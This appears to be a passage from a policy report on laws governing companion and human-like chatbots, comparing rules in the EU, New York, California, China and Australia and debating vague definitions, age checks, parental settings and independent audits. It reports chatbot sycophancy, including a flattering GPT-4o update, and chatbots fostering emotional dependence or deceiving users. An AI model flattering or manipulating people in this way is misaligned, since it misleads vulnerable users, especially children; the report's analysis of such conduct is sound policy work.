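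Australia's parliament passed a broader law in November 2026, the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services to reduce foreseeable harm before it happens. The Act sets minimum safety standards for services including games, apps and AI chatbots, with penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's global revenue, according to WPXI's *Australia passes online safety law*. The bill that the House of Representatives first passed in October included restrictions on chatbots that try to create "emotional intimacy". The opposition calls the law a threat to free speech and has promised to repeal it if elected in 2028.

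| Law | Status | Main duty for human-like chatbots | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Applies since 2 August 2026 | Tell users that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | All users |
| New York, 2025 law | In force since November 2025 | Give notice at the start and every three hours; respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | Users of companion chatbots |
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Give notice if users could be misled; remind known minors to take breaks | Users of companion chatbots, with extra rules for minors |
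| China, interim measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Avoid inducing dependence; make leaving easy | Users of human-like AI services |
| New York, 2026 law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Do not offer any of 12 "unsafe" features | Minors, and users whose age the company has not checked |
| Australia, Digital Duty of Care Act | Passed in November 2026 | Reduce foreseeable harm | Users of online services, including chatbots |

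Children confide in chatbots. Sky News Arabia describes a survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 by the country's online safety regulator. Of those who had used AI assistants or companions, 54 percent had done so for personal or social reasons, and about a third had shared personal or sensitive information. These figures don't measure whether the behaviour harms children.

The evidence for New York's restrictions varies in strength. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues give some support to the rule against sycophancy, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues partly supports the rule against claiming emotions. But the friendlier models in that trial also differed in other ways, and both studies tested only adults. The limit on memory has the least support because memory mostly had no effect on attachment in the trial, though the limit may still protect children's privacy.

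### Vague definitions and lost benefits

The New York law does not define "flattery" or "sycophancy". If a 15-year-old asks for feedback on an essay with a strong opening, it is useful for the assistant to say the opening is strong, but a cautious company might train its assistant to avoid praise altogether. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, says in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that broad wording makes it unclear where normal conversation ends and illegal behaviour begins. The attorney general can issue more detailed rules, which may solve part of the problem.

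*NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026) reports that business groups also call the law unconstitutionally vague and too broad. Vagueness is a particular problem in a law that restricts speech, because companies unsure of what it bans may also avoid replies that are lawful.

The law would clearly prohibit some useful features. An assistant could not take a child's nut allergy into account when suggesting a recipe the next day, because the law restricts the use of health information from earlier sessions. It also could not ask how a child was feeling after an unusually bleak message, if the question went beyond a direct response to that message. Lawmakers could reduce these problems by allowing assistants to remember information for safety and to ask about a child's welfare.

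*S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from the New York business group The Business Council, warned that an earlier version of the bill would cut minors off from educational tools. Companies might decide that blocking minors is easier than building a separate version for them. Character.AI stopped offering its chatbots to minors after lawsuits, although no ban required it to.

Age checks can also affect adults. Under the New York law, a company may offer the restricted features only after it has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. A user's own statement is not enough, so adults who refuse a check will get the children's version. To limit the loss of privacy, the law requires companies to delete age information after use and to offer a method that either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

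Ambrose argues against age checks for everyone, bans on chatbots for minors, time limits set by law and reliance on warning labels. Ambrose prefers a child setting that parents would need to turn on only once per device and that would not require apps to collect more personal data. Parents could also set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off notifications, as a bill introduced in the US Senate in April 2026 would allow. Families could then choose different rules for a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old.

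This would preserve more of the benefits and collect less data, but it depends on parents knowing about the settings and using them. It would do little for a child whose parents are absent or are the reason the child wants someone to talk to. Parents also cannot see what a company trained its model to do. A time limit would not stop an assistant from telling a teenager that every quarrel was someone else's fault, though Ambrose accuses lawmakers of making such sycophancy a scapegoat.

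### Whether companies should check themselves

Most of these rules work only if somebody can tell when a company breaks them. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) argues that companies should not judge themselves. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, points out that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, depend mainly on companies' own assessments. The company chooses the test, decides what counts as harmful behaviour and publishes the result.

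Belli's experience with social media is a reason to doubt that companies will share data voluntarily. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of researchers studying political advertising on its platform, and in 2023 Twitter ended free access to its data for academics. Chatbots are harder to study than public posts because only the user and the company can see a conversation, so outsiders often have to ask users to donate their chats. Belli compares this with food safety, where the law defines what is safe and public authorities take samples.

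OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update supports his argument, because the company approved the model after its own tests and a user trial went well. But an outside auditor would also have needed a test that could detect the flattery. Food inspectors can look for known bacteria, whereas experts and ordinary raters often disagree about which replies are manipulative. If the law does not define flattery or manipulation, auditors have to choose a definition themselves.

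AI companies already face some outside checks. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to let independent evaluators test their most powerful models, with some exceptions. Boston 25 News reports that California passed a law in September 2026 requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. In October, eight American states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents, but usually only after people have complained of harm.

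Auditors could first check what the company rewarded in training, what instructions it gave the assistant, and whether it chose between versions by comparing sales or the time users spent. None of these checks depends on a definition of manipulation. For the investment app, the records would help auditors judge whether the flattery was incidental and whether it led customers to buy. Reviewing them would also expose fewer private conversations than searching users' chats.
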